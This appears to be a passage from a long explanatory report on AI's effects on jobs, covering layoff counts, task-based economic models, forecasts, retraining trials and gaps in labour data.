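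Almost all respondents answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems, and the mood may well have worsened since. On the other hand, the survey spread through departmental mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, and worried people may have been more likely to fill it in. Brandenberger and colleagues call it an informal temperature check and warn against treating it as rigorous data.

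The question also combines several reasons for leaving. Some respondents expect universities to hire fewer people, and one imagined an administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI use for a professor and a $40,000 postdoc. Others don't enjoy mathematics when AI does most of the proving. A respondent whose chance of staying fell from 80% to 75% counts the same as one whose chance fell from 80% to 10%, so the 69.9% doesn't measure how many will leave.

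None of this measures job losses. Universities might advertise as many posts next year as this year, and a few respondents thought AI could increase demand for mathematicians. But if good students leave because they expect posts to disappear, mathematics will have fewer young researchers even if every post survives.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Announced layoffs fall between expected and measured job losses, because the employer has decided on the cuts but may not have made them. The most quoted count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. The firm adds up the cuts that US-based employers announce and sorts them by the reasons the employers give. The totals below come from its November report, as given in Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) and Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly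 total since May* (2026).

| January to November | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All announced cuts | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
| Cuts attributed to AI | 54,694 | 142,393 |
| All other cuts | 1,116,127 | 550,117 |
| AI's share | 5% | 21% |

Job cuts attributed to AI rose by 160%, but AI's share of all job cuts rose much more because other cuts fell by half. About half of that drop came from government, which had announced exceptionally large cuts in 2025. If other cuts had stayed at their 2025 level, AI's share this year would have been 11%.

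The total for AI is also small, at about one job for every 1,100 people in the American workforce, which is too few for the national studies of unemployment to detect. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) quotes Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, who sees no sign in the data that AI is replacing workers on a large scale.

The monthly figures vary too much to track AI's effect on workplaces. Employers attributed 112,713 cuts to AI from January to July, 8,688 over the next three months, and 20,992 in November. A few large announcements can cause such changes. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, names Block, Snap and Atlassian among the technology companies that cited AI earlier in the year.

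November's rise may come largely from one company. Procter & Gamble, a household-goods company based in Ohio, said that month that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030, and named AI among the reasons. Consumer-goods companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, up from 2,304 a year earlier, and employers in Ohio announced 15,790, up from 1,380. Procter & Gamble probably accounts for most of both numbers. If Challenger attributed the whole plan to AI, the plan would also make up most of November's AI total, although many of those jobs will exist for years and AI is only one of the reasons for cutting them.

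Nobody checks the reasons employers give for layoffs, and employers have some motives to exaggerate AI's part. Investors may respond better to news of greater efficiency than to news of weak sales or overhiring. A company that sells AI can present its own layoffs as proof that the product works. Some employers may also be cutting staff because of what they expect AI to do, or to pay for AI. In each case, workers lose their jobs even though AI hasn't yet taken over their work.

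Other employers have reasons not to mention AI when they announce layoffs. Blaming it can anger customers, frighten the remaining staff and draw attention from politicians, while "restructuring" is vague enough to describe almost any cut. Employers attributed 33% of November's cuts to market and economic conditions, the most common reason. Some of the employers who gave that reason may be able to manage with fewer people only because of AI.

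The count also misses reductions that need no announcement, such as when a client stops using a freelance writer or a call centre doesn't replace staff who leave. The shortfall of young workers in American payroll records came from reduced hiring, so even a complete and accurate list of layoffs would leave most of it out.

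## Economic models and forecasts of future effects

Economists who expect AI to change little and those who expect it to upend work mostly agree that total employment has hardly moved and that young workers in jobs exposed to AI have fallen behind. These economists disagree about what will happen as AI improves. Daron Acemoglu's best-known estimate is that AI raises productivity by less than 1% in ten years, while in one of Anton Korinek's scenarios wages collapse within about 20 years. Both economists start from much the same model of work but make different assumptions about which tasks people will keep.

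### The task model

Most of this research builds on a model by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale. The model treats production as a list of tasks, each done by people or machines, whichever is cheaper. When machines take over a task, workers lose the income from it, which is the *displacement effect*. Production also gets cheaper, so the economy grows and demand rises for the tasks people still do, which is the *productivity effect*. Over time, people may also find work in new tasks that machines can't do, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call *reinstatement*.

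Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, and buyers spend the same share of their money on each. People do 60 of the tasks and machines do 40. Output is worth $1,000, so wages total $600. AI then takes over six of the 60 tasks at 27% lower cost.

| Step | Tasks done by people | Output | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | $1,000 | $600 |
| AI takes over six tasks | 54 | $1,000 | $540 |
| Lower costs raise output by 1.9% | 54 | $1,019 | $550 |
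| Five new tasks for people replace five old machine tasks | 59 | $1,019 | $601 |

The 1.9% is the share of tasks multiplied by the logarithm of the fall in cost, 0.06 × ln(1/0.73).

Workers end up about where they started, but only because of the new tasks. Without those, output would have to grow by 11% to bring wages back to $600, which would require AI to do the six tasks for about a sixth of what people cost. A machine only slightly cheaper than a person is therefore the worst kind for workers, since it replaces them in the same tasks but adds little growth. The example also assumes a fixed number of machines. If firms can keep building more, output keeps growing, and wages may recover even without new tasks.

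Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that workers do better when automation arrives alongside new labour-intensive tasks. They say it is uncertain whether AI will create such tasks on a large scale.

### Expert tasks and novice tasks

The example treats all tasks as alike, but some are much harder to learn than others. David Autor and Neil Thompson's 2025 paper "Expertise" builds a theory on this difference. In their theory, a job's pay depends partly on how many people can do its hardest remaining tasks, so losing an expert task and losing a novice task have opposite effects on pay.

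Taxi driving shows what happens when a machine takes over the expert part of a job. Drivers used to need detailed knowledge of a city's streets, but satellite navigation now gives it to anyone with a licence. Suppose 2,000 people in a city know the streets well enough to drive a taxi, and they earn $30 an hour. With navigation, 20,000 people could do the job. Competition brings pay down to $20, fares fall, and demand for rides grows enough to employ 3,000 drivers. Employment rises by half, but the drivers who spent years learning the streets lose a third of their pay.

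Automation can have the opposite effect on bookkeeping. Suppose a firm's ten bookkeepers spend 60% of their time typing in receipts, which most people could learn to do in a week, and the rest deciding how to treat unusual payments. If software enters the receipts, the firm needs only four bookkeepers, and all four must be good at handling the unusual payments. Fewer people can do that, so pay rises. Anyone hired mainly to type has to find other work.

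AI can have either effect on the same occupation. The assistant in the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond gave beginners some of the know-how of experienced colleagues, much as navigation software did for taxi drivers. An agent that closes routine cases by itself is more like the receipt-reading software in bookkeeping. American payroll data show fewer young workers and steady or growing numbers of older ones, which is closer to the bookkeeping case. But the theory also predicts higher pay for those who remain, and base pay in those records has barely diverged. In the British study, both pay and employment fell, which fits a general drop in demand better than either of Autor and Thompson's cases.

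### Acemoglu's estimate of the productivity gain

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Acemoglu uses the task model to estimate how much AI could add to total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. For small changes, the model reduces to a multiplication:

gain in TFP = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* explains how the estimates were calculated. About 20% of American job tasks are exposed to AI, according to a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues. Within ten years, firms could profitably automate about 23% of the computer-vision tasks that AI could take over. Multiplying these two shares gives 4.6% of tasks. Other studies put the saving on labour costs at about 27%, but labour is only a little over half of the total cost of these tasks, so the total saving on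 them is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives an overall cost saving of 0.66% over ten years.

Acemoglu suspects that even this is too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. When he allows for harder tasks, the gain falls to around 0.5%. He told MIT that this is "better than zero" but disappointing compared with what the industry has promised.

All three inputs now look low. The 20% comes from 2023 ratings, which predate most of today's AI software. The 23% applies to computer vision, which costs more to adapt to each use than a general-purpose model does. The 27% comes from trials in which a chatbot helped a person. An agent that finishes a task alone can save much more, though checking its work reduces the saving.

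| | Acemoglu | More generous assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed | 20% | 40% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 60% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 50% |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.4% |

The right-hand column is an illustration, not a forecast. Its gain is ten times as large, but still only about 0.6% a year, so someone who expects AI to transform the economy has to reject the formula as well as the inputs. There are good reasons to do so if AI becomes very capable. The formula adds up savings on tasks that people already do, so it leaves out new products and faster scientific research. For example, AI-generated solutions to open mathematical problems barely count as a cost saving on existing work, however valuable they turn out to be.

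The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's framework but draws on newer studies of tasks and of firms that have adopted AI. It counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. Like Acemoglu's framework, it does not account for new products and discoveries.

Firms' experience so far is closer to Acemoglu's view. *Firm Data on AI* (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. The same executives expect a productivity gain of about 1.4% over the next three years, more than double the gain Acemoglu's formula gives for ten years. They probably had output per worker in mind rather than TFP, so the two figures are not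 exactly comparable, but if even half the gain they expect occurs, his estimate will be too low well before the ten years are over.

### Wages when AI can do nearly everything

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) examine what happens if automation extends beyond a few per cent of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do all the work people do. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that the maximum complexity AI can handle grows exponentially.

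In their model, automation first raises wages and later lowers them. The 100-task economy shows roughly why. If output rises by 15% each time AI takes over six more tasks, then when people go from 60 tasks to 54, their share of output falls by a tenth, but total wages rise by 3.5% (0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035). When they go from 12 tasks to six, their share halves, and total wages fall by 42.5%. Total wages start to fall when people have about 46 tasks left. A long period in which automation and wages rise together would therefore be weak evidence that wages will keep rising as automation continues.

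The long-run outcome depends on how complex human work can get. If there is a limit, AI eventually passes it, and wages collapse no matter how much people save and invest. If there is no limit, and enough of the work is complex, wages rise forever. Korinek and Suh based their timelines for the first case on an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said in May 2023 that AGI might arrive in five to 20 years. Their baseline scenario reaches full automation in 20 years and their aggressive one in five. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek adds that wages may also fall without full automation if AI takes over tasks too quickly, because displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks before the economy has built enough capital to employ them productively.

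Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts where Korinek and Suh's pessimistic scenarios end, with AI that can do all economically valuable work. In Restrepo's set-up, people and computing power (compute) can both supply any kind of work ω:

$$X(\omega) = L(\omega) + \frac{Q(\omega)}{\alpha(\omega)}$$

Here $X$ is the total amount of that work, $L$ is the part people do, $Q$ is the compute devoted to it, and $\alpha$ is the compute needed to match one unit of human work. An employer won't pay a person much more than it costs to get the same work from compute, so the wage can't rise much above $\alpha$ times the price of compute.

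This step depends on compute becoming cheap, because replacing people with AGI is worthwhile only if it costs less than paying them. If replacing an hour of a tax adviser's work takes $200 worth of compute, an adviser who charges $60 is still cheaper, even though AI could do everything the adviser does. If the compute costs $5, nobody needs to pay the adviser $60. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, praise the model for defining AGI in economic terms and describe its predictions as applying to a world that has both AGI and abundant compute.

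Restrepo divides work into bottlenecks, which are essential for growth, and supplementary work, which is not. As compute expands, the economy automates all the bottlenecks but may leave some supplementary work to people. Fortune (2026) quotes his suggestion that much of today's work "may never be automated" because compute has more important uses. People could therefore still have jobs, but their work would matter very little to the economy, and in Restrepo's model labour's share of national income falls towards zero. For example, if all human work is worth as much as 100 units of compute, workers receive half of total income when the economy has 100 units, 9% when it has 1,000 and 1% when it has 10,000, although each worker's pay stays the same.

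### The assumption that divides the two sides

Acemoglu estimates that AI will leave more than 95% of tasks unaffected after ten years. In Restrepo's model, compute can do every task. The two sides disagree about whether people will always keep a large set of tasks that they can do more cheaply than AI. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise if people keep such a set and collapse if they don't, so an economist can accept all of the model's mathematics and still be optimistic.

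The five new tasks in the example raised wages because AI couldn't do them. If AI can learn a new task as soon as a firm invents it, reinstatement no longer raises wages.

Economists often reply with comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing takes time away from legal work. Similarly, AI that outperforms people at everything might leave them plenty to do, as long as there are more valuable uses for the AI. That argument is sound, but comparative advantage only guarantees that people have work, not that it pays well. The lawyer's hours are limited, whereas firms can build more data centres, and each new one makes it cheaper to have AI do the typing too.

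Current evidence doesn't settle which side is right, because AI still fails at a lot of ordinary work. But the evidence suggests that the set of tasks AI can't do has shrunk faster since 2024 than Acemoglu's inputs implied.

### Breadth, speed and adoption

According to Bengio and colleagues, the size of the effects will depend on how broad AI's abilities become, how quickly they improve, and how fast firms adopt them. The economists disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about how broad those abilities will be. The pace of improvement and adoption will determine how much time workers have to adjust.

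Suppose demand for an occupation will eventually fall by 40%, and 5% of its workers retire or change careers each year. If the fall takes 25 years, the occupation shrinks by about 2% a year, and employers can avoid layoffs by replacing only three of every five people who leave. If it takes five years, employers who stop hiring will still have 77 workers for every 60 they need. The long-run effect on employment is the same, but the faster fall causes mass layoffs and several years with no new hires.

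Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who both contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, have argued elsewhere that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, however capable it becomes, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. In medicine, for example, an AI system that matches doctors' diagnoses in research often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training before hospitals use it widely, according to Bengio and colleagues. Small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack the expertise and infrastructure to adopt AI.

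Programming is the best counterexample, since coding assistants became common among developers within one to four years of release. Developers needed no regulator's approval, could try the assistants cheaply, and could see immediately whether the code ran.

Adoption surveys offer support for both fast and slow forecasts of AI's spread. *Firm Data on AI* finds that 69% of firms use AI, which suggests very fast diffusion, but their executives use it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Few firms have reorganised their work around it. Agents may shorten that reorganisation, since an agent that can operate a firm's existing software requires less change than a tool that needs its own system. A forecast of decades therefore seems too slow for office work, though it may well be right for hospitals and courts.

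### The OECD's scenarios for 2030

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, worked with the Safety Report's writers on four scenarios for how far AI might advance by 2030. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), published on the same day as the Safety Report, contains the full analysis and treats all four scenarios as plausible.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
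|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but makes errors and needs a lot of help | Passenger aircraft speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can operate a computer and correct some of its own mistakes | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many digital tasks that take people a month | Computing power under Moore's law |
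| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people in cognitive work, though robots mostly still lag | DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

The evidence as of December 2026 best fits the "progress continues" scenario. AI can already do software tasks that take people hours, the level the first scenario gives for 2030, and it has kept improving. A month of work is about 170 hours, roughly two doublings from the week-long tasks that METR reported in November. Even at the old, slower pace of one doubling every seven months, AI would be able to do month-long tasks in early 2028, and to do them with an 80% success rate around the start of 2030.

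However, AI is strongest in software. It still falls short of professionals on most Remote Labor Index projects and in Epoch AI's tests on work done by Epoch's own staff. Outside programming and mathematics, today's AI is often closer to the useful assistant of the second scenario. But one condition for the fourth scenario is that AI contributes more and more to its own development, and OpenAI's agents already complete some of the company's research tasks without help. Acceleration is a serious possibility, though not yet the best description of the current situation.

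Faster AI progress can affect jobs differently depending on how well prepared workers are. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) bases its scenarios on these two factors. Its most hopeful scenario combines exponential progress in AI with a workforce that is ready to use it.

### Labour, capital and countries

Bengio and colleagues warn that AI may shift income from workers to the owners of capital, such as shareholders in firms that build or use it. This can happen even when no worker loses money. In the 100-task example, total wages rose from $600 to $601, while the income of the machines' owners rose from $400 to $418. The owners received nearly all of the gain, even though new tasks had replaced almost all of the lost ones.

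A worker whose pension fund holds shares gets some of that money back. But the richest tenth of Americans held 71.2% of the country's wealth in 2025, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), so most of the money would go to people who are already rich. Inequality among workers could fall if AI takes over expert tasks and lowers the pay of highly paid professionals. But Bengio and colleagues find that, for now, AI mainly benefits high earners in cognitive jobs.

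The International AI Safety Report 2026 predicts that rich economies will benefit from AI sooner than poorer ones, because they have more skilled workers and better digital infrastructure. It cites an estimate that AI's effect on growth in advanced economies will be more than twice its effect in low-income ones. Part of the profit from AI used in a poorer country would also go to foreign companies that own the models and data centres.

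Bengio and colleagues add that AI could give firms less reason to offshore services, since they could automate them at home instead. That would close off a route out of poverty that several countries have taken. Harrington's argument about call centres implies the opposite, because AI that removes language barriers makes offshoring easier. Both effects could occur in turn, with AI first helping Filipino agents serve more foreign customers and later replacing those agents.

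### What economists expect

The largest recent survey of expert opinion shows that most economists don't share Korinek and Suh's worries, even when they imagine very capable AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares forecasts by academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with a record of accuracy, and the general public. The median respondent in each group expects AI to advance substantially by 2030 and the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically predict growth of 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

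Economists gave a 47% chance to a moderate scenario, in which AI can run semi-autonomous research laboratories by 2030, and a 14% chance to a rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives Pulitzer-worthy novels and robots that can navigate any home or factory as examples of the rapid scenario. Wladawsky-Berger lists the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario.

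| United States, rapid scenario | 2025 | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 59% | 55% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |

After 25 years, an economy growing at 3.5% a year would be about 30% larger than one growing at 2.4%. The fall in participation is a better measure of lost work than the unemployment rate. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a summary that equates a participation rate of 55% with "roughly 10 million fewer jobs". The researchers equate one percentage point with about 2.76 million people, so the full decline would be about 21 million. The 10 million figure is lower because the paper attributes only about half of the decline to AI. Most of the rest presumably reflects an ageing population.

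Unemployment settling at 6% would be hard to explain if machines outperformed people at most tasks and compute were cheap, but many of the economists seem to doubt that such AI would spread quickly. InvestmentNews reports that they repeatedly mentioned trade tensions and limits on energy and data-centre construction. The study also found that experts disagree about the economy mainly because they differ on what highly capable AI would do to it, and much less because they differ on how soon such AI will arrive. More impressive AI models may therefore do little to reduce the disagreement.

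### What employers expect

Executives surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* between November 2025 and January 2026 forecast that AI would raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over three years, according to FM magazine's *Businesses foresee productivity gains as AI adoption accelerates*. In Britain, about two-thirds of the fall in employment would come from slower hiring rather than redundancies, AI News reports.

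American executives expect a larger cut of 1.2%, while American employees expect AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%. Executives know more about hiring plans, so their answer probably deserves more weight. A 1.2% cut across the whole workforce would mean about 1.9 million fewer jobs, but the loss would be hard to detect in national data because it would be spread over three years. Executives can only speak for existing firms, though, and some of the lost jobs could reappear at new ones.

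For *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026), published on 3 December, the World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,500 large employers with over 24 million workers in 55 economies. From their answers, it projects that 217 million jobs will appear and 128 million will disappear by 2032, a net gain of 89 million, or 6% of current employment. The previous edition projected 170 million new jobs and 92 million lost ones by 2030, according to Ni (2026), in *AI is speeding workforce turnover*. Both projections have risen, losses by a larger percentage than gains.

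These totals cover every cause, including trade conflicts and climate policy. AI is the largest single source of both new and lost jobs, but its net contribution is only 0.4 million. THISDAYLIVE's *WEF* (2026) gives the rounded gross figures as 19 million created and 18 million eliminated. Because both figures are rough estimates, such a small difference is almost no evidence of whether AI will add or remove jobs overall, and if employers have underestimated the losses by 5%, AI destroys more jobs than it creates.

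The expected turnover is more informative for workers than the net figure. The largest expected gains are in farming, construction, nursing and food service, and the largest losses are among cashiers, stock clerks and administrative assistants. Web developers and software testers are among the fastest-declining roles. A growing working-age population is projected to add 11.2 million jobs, far more than AI, but many of those jobs will be in different countries from the ones that disappear. Moving to a similar job often won't help either, because 44% of the roles most similar to a declining one are also declining. About six in ten routes from a declining role to a growing one lead into a different family of jobs.

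## Evidence on policies for affected workers

The International AI Safety Report 2026 recommends no policy, but it discusses four: retraining people who have to move into a different kind of work, slowing the deployment of AI, steering its development towards systems that complement workers, and collecting data on its effects once firms use it. Retraining has by far the most evidence behind it, though most of that evidence comes from people who lost their jobs before ChatGPT existed.

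### A randomised trial of job centres

Both retraining studies that Bengio and colleagues cite cover the same American programmes. Under the Workforce Investment Act of 1998 (WIA) and the law that replaced it in 2014, the federal government has funded job centres that offer three levels of help. Anyone can use basic services, such as a room with resources for job hunting. Some people also get help from staff, including one-to-one advice and skills assessments, and some get money for training.

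From November 2011 to April 2013, the research company Mathematica and its partners randomly assigned more than 34,000 job seekers in 28 areas to one of three groups. They also chose the areas at random, so the results apply to the programmes nationwide.

| Group | Help available from the programmes | Enrolled in any training within 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Basic services | 34% |
| Staff help | Basic services and staff help | 41% |
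| Full | Basic services, staff help and training money | 50% |

McConnell, Fortson and colleagues (2016) found in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* that after 15 months, staff help had raised earnings by about $600 a quarter, or 17%. Training money had not yet raised earnings, but about 15% of the job seekers were still in training.

The follow-up, Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, used surveys to estimate that staff help raised earnings by $7,100, or 20%, over 30 months. Official records show a gain of $3,300, or 7%, over 36 months. The smaller figure is easier to believe, because the records don't depend on memory and the staff-help group got only 27 more minutes of one-to-one assistance on average than the basic group. Even on that figure, society gained about $3,000 per person after costs. Some of the gain may have come at the expense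 of other job seekers, because unemployment was about 8% in 2012 and people who got better advice may have taken jobs that others would have got.

Training money still showed no benefit after 30 months, but the trial was a weak test of it. People without access to the money often paid for training themselves or found other funding, so enrolment was only nine percentage points higher in the full group than in the staff-help group. If training raised earnings by $1,500 a quarter for everyone who enrolled, average quarterly earnings would be only about $135 higher in the full group than in the staff-help group. The survey was too imprecise to confirm even the $340 quarterly gap between the full and basic groups.

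The trial offers some clues about what goes wrong. About one in five trainees in the full group left a programme early, and only 41% of those who trained for a specific occupation found a job in it. Mathematica cites other studies in which training designed closely with employers for particular industries did work.

### Retraining for workers in exposed jobs

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) studied trainees in these programmes from 2012 to 2023. Trainees were not randomly assigned, so the researchers matched each one with someone who got only job-search help. The two people in each pair left the programmes in the same year, came from the same broad occupational group and had similar exposure to AI. The researchers also matched them as closely as they could on age, sex, education, location and other characteristics.

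The study began with 1.6 million periods of training, but only 22% had complete occupation codes, and the final sample has 108,215. In the nine months after the programme, trainees from the more exposed half of occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches, a gain of about 14%. This gain was about 25% smaller than the gain for trainees from less exposed jobs.

Trainees who aimed for another highly exposed occupation gained only about $1,040 a quarter, 29% less than the average exposed trainee. Hyman and colleagues describe them as deepening their AI skills, which is misleading because the most exposed occupations in the sample include cashiers, office clerks and customer service representatives, and someone who trains as a clerk hasn't necessarily learned anything about AI. The result is stronger evidence for training exposed workers for less exposed jobs than for the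 claim that learning to use AI pays badly.

A revised version of the paper, with data extended to 2024, supports that reading. Hyman and colleagues find that the gain for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute the rise mainly to moves into less exposed occupations, and to a lesser extent to courses that teach skills that complement AI.

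Matching can't remove every difference between the groups. Caseworkers decide who gets training, and they may pick people who are more determined or who already have an employer in mind. But the pairs had similar earnings beforehand, which makes a large bias less likely. The main analysis also includes only people with earnings in all six quarters studied, although relaxing that rule hardly changed the result.

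Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on retraining "mixed" because the matched study by Hyman and colleagues found a large gain and the trial found none. The two results are less contradictory than that suggests, because the trial could easily have missed a gain as large as the one in the matched study. The trial also took place when jobs were scarce, while the matched study's gains came largely from years when employers were short of workers. If AI caused a broad fall in hiring, retraining would therefore probably work worst when the most people needed it.

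### Slowing deployment and steering development

There is much less evidence for pacing and steering. For these measures, Bengio and colleagues cite a 2019 OpenAI paper on how to release language models and a 2020 article by Acemoglu and Restrepo, "The Wrong Kind of AI?", neither of which tests how the measures affect workers.

Pacing deployment could let an occupation shrink through retirements instead of layoffs, if it slows the decline enough. But a delay also postpones benefits, including those for workers. In the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, beginners gained most from the AI assistant, and a two-year delay would have deprived them of two years of faster learning. A country that slowed deployment on its own might also lose work to foreign firms that didn't.

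Steering means using taxes, subsidies, research funding or other incentives to favour AI that creates new tasks for people or makes them more productive. If it worked, it would avoid the choice between growth and jobs. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can reliably tell in advance whether a system will displace workers or help them. A model that drafts replies for a support worker to edit can also send them without the worker. The employer makes that choice, often long after the developer has finished the model. Incentives might therefore work better if they were aimed at employers rather than developers, but policymakers would need a way to tell the two uses apart.

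Tests on real work tasks indicate which occupations are likely to change first, but not whether employment or pay will fall.

### Acting early or waiting

Throughout their report, Bengio and colleagues return to a problem they call the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects arrives slowly. Governments may therefore entrench the wrong measure if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait.

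An early policy response could go wrong. For example, a government that reacted to ChatGPT in early 2023 by paying young people to learn to code would have prepared them for an occupation where young workers' employment has since fallen.

Good evidence can take most of a decade to produce. The US Department of Labor launched its evaluation of the job centres in 2008, and the first earnings results came out in 2016. A similar trial for workers displaced by AI, launched now, would produce its first results in about 2034. By then, the AI systems that displaced those workers would no longer be in use, and some of the occupations they trained for might also be shrinking.

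The dilemma is less severe for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse. More staff at job centres would probably help people regardless of why they lost their jobs, and small training trials could start before anyone knows how large AI's effect will be. A ban on some kinds of automation, or a large new college programme, is much harder to undo.

Researchers cited in the International AI Safety Report 2026 want policy to be adaptable but also predictable enough for firms to invest and workers to choose their training. These aims conflict if a government changes its policies every year. A government could reconcile them by setting rules in advance for how policy will respond to changing conditions. For example, it could automatically extend unemployment benefits when unemployment in occupations exposed to AI passes a set level. But this requires timely data by occupation, which few governments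 have.

### What the data leave out

The main gaps in the data are AI use by occupation, its links to wages and hiring, and the new jobs AI creates. Denmark can at least match survey answers to official records, but in the United States the data are held in separate places, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) and the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* explain.

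| American source | What it covers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey | About 60,000 households a month | Enough people in each occupation |
| Employer survey of occupations | Hundreds of thousands of employers | Year-to-year changes and the reasons for them |
| Survey of hiring and separations | 7,000–8,000 businesses a month | Occupations |
| Unemployment insurance wage records | Nearly all employees, every quarter | Occupation and hours, in most states |

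If each household has one worker, the household survey would include about 19 people from an occupation of 50,000 in a workforce of 160 million. Even if it asked all 19 about AI, there would be too few answers to learn much about the occupation.

The wage records have the opposite problem, since they cover almost all workers but usually omit their occupations. Adding an occupation code would probably be the most valuable improvement. It would let researchers follow small occupations every quarter, and might have kept Hyman and colleagues from having to discard most of their sample. The states collect these records, so Congress would have to require the change or pay for it. Employers would also have to translate their job titles into official codes.

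New jobs are harder to count because an occupation needs a recognised name before a survey can classify people in it. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of standard data when technology changes. This gap could make AI's effect on jobs look worse than it is, since surveys already have codes for the jobs AI removes but not for some of the jobs it creates.

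### American efforts to collect data in 2026

In an instruction attached to the 2026 federal budget, Congress told the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) to track AI's effects, including "job loss, creation, and displacement". Nine senators from both parties followed up in the spring with a letter urging better surveys. In June, Senator Kelly's office (2026) proposed asking businesses every quarter for ten years about AI and its effect on their workforce, along with an annual government report.

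The Bureau's most concrete plan is to add questions on AI to its time-use survey for two years starting in January 2027. FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) reports that this would be the first federal survey to link people's AI use to a detailed record of their day, although the questions still needed clearance from the White House budget office. The survey should show which tasks people use AI for, but it can't show whether they later lose their jobs because it records only one day.

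The Labor Department has also turned to companies that sell AI for data. In Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026), acting labor secretary Keith Sonderling says that "the government does not have the data", names OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among the firms that have agreed to share theirs, and promises to publish the findings. Company data could be much faster and more detailed than a survey, but the firms have a commercial interest in the results, and their data covers how people use their products rather than what happens to those people's jobs.

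Three states have gone further by requiring companies to disclose AI's role in layoffs, according to Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026). California's governor signed its version, Senate Bill 951, on 30 September. Employers there already had to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, relocations and closures. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that these notices must now include information about AI when it wholly or substantially causes the displacement by replacing or automating jobs. The state's union federation sponsored the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

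These notices will be stronger evidence than the voluntary statements in the Challenger count because employers are legally required to file them. They will still depend on how each employer interprets "substantially" and, like that count, will miss firms that stop hiring juniors. A federal bill from November 2025 would cover this gap better. It would require listed companies and federal agencies to report hiring, retraining and posts left unfilled because of AI, as well as layoffs, according to the National Law Review's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025). Even complete reports couldn't prove that AI was the cause when a firm had also lost customers or moved work abroad.

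### Targeted help or income for everyone

Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* (2026) argues for targeted, adaptive policy rather than sweeping intervention because AI's effects will be uneven. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* suggests that the target could be narrow. It scores 300 occupations on how well their workers could cope with losing a job. Of the 34.7 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 23.9 million are in occupations with above-median scores. Only 3.3 million, or 2.5% of the workforce studied, combine high exposure with a low capacity to adapt.

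The figure of 3.3 million depends on a strict cut-off, since 10.8 million of the most exposed workers are not above the median. Scores for whole occupations also hide differences between the people in them. A 45-year-old software developer with savings and contacts gets the same score as a 23-year-old with neither, yet the payroll data show that the younger one is at greater risk. Existing programmes could also miss younger workers, because the job centres' programme for dislocated workers mainly serves people who have lost a job, not graduates who can't find one.

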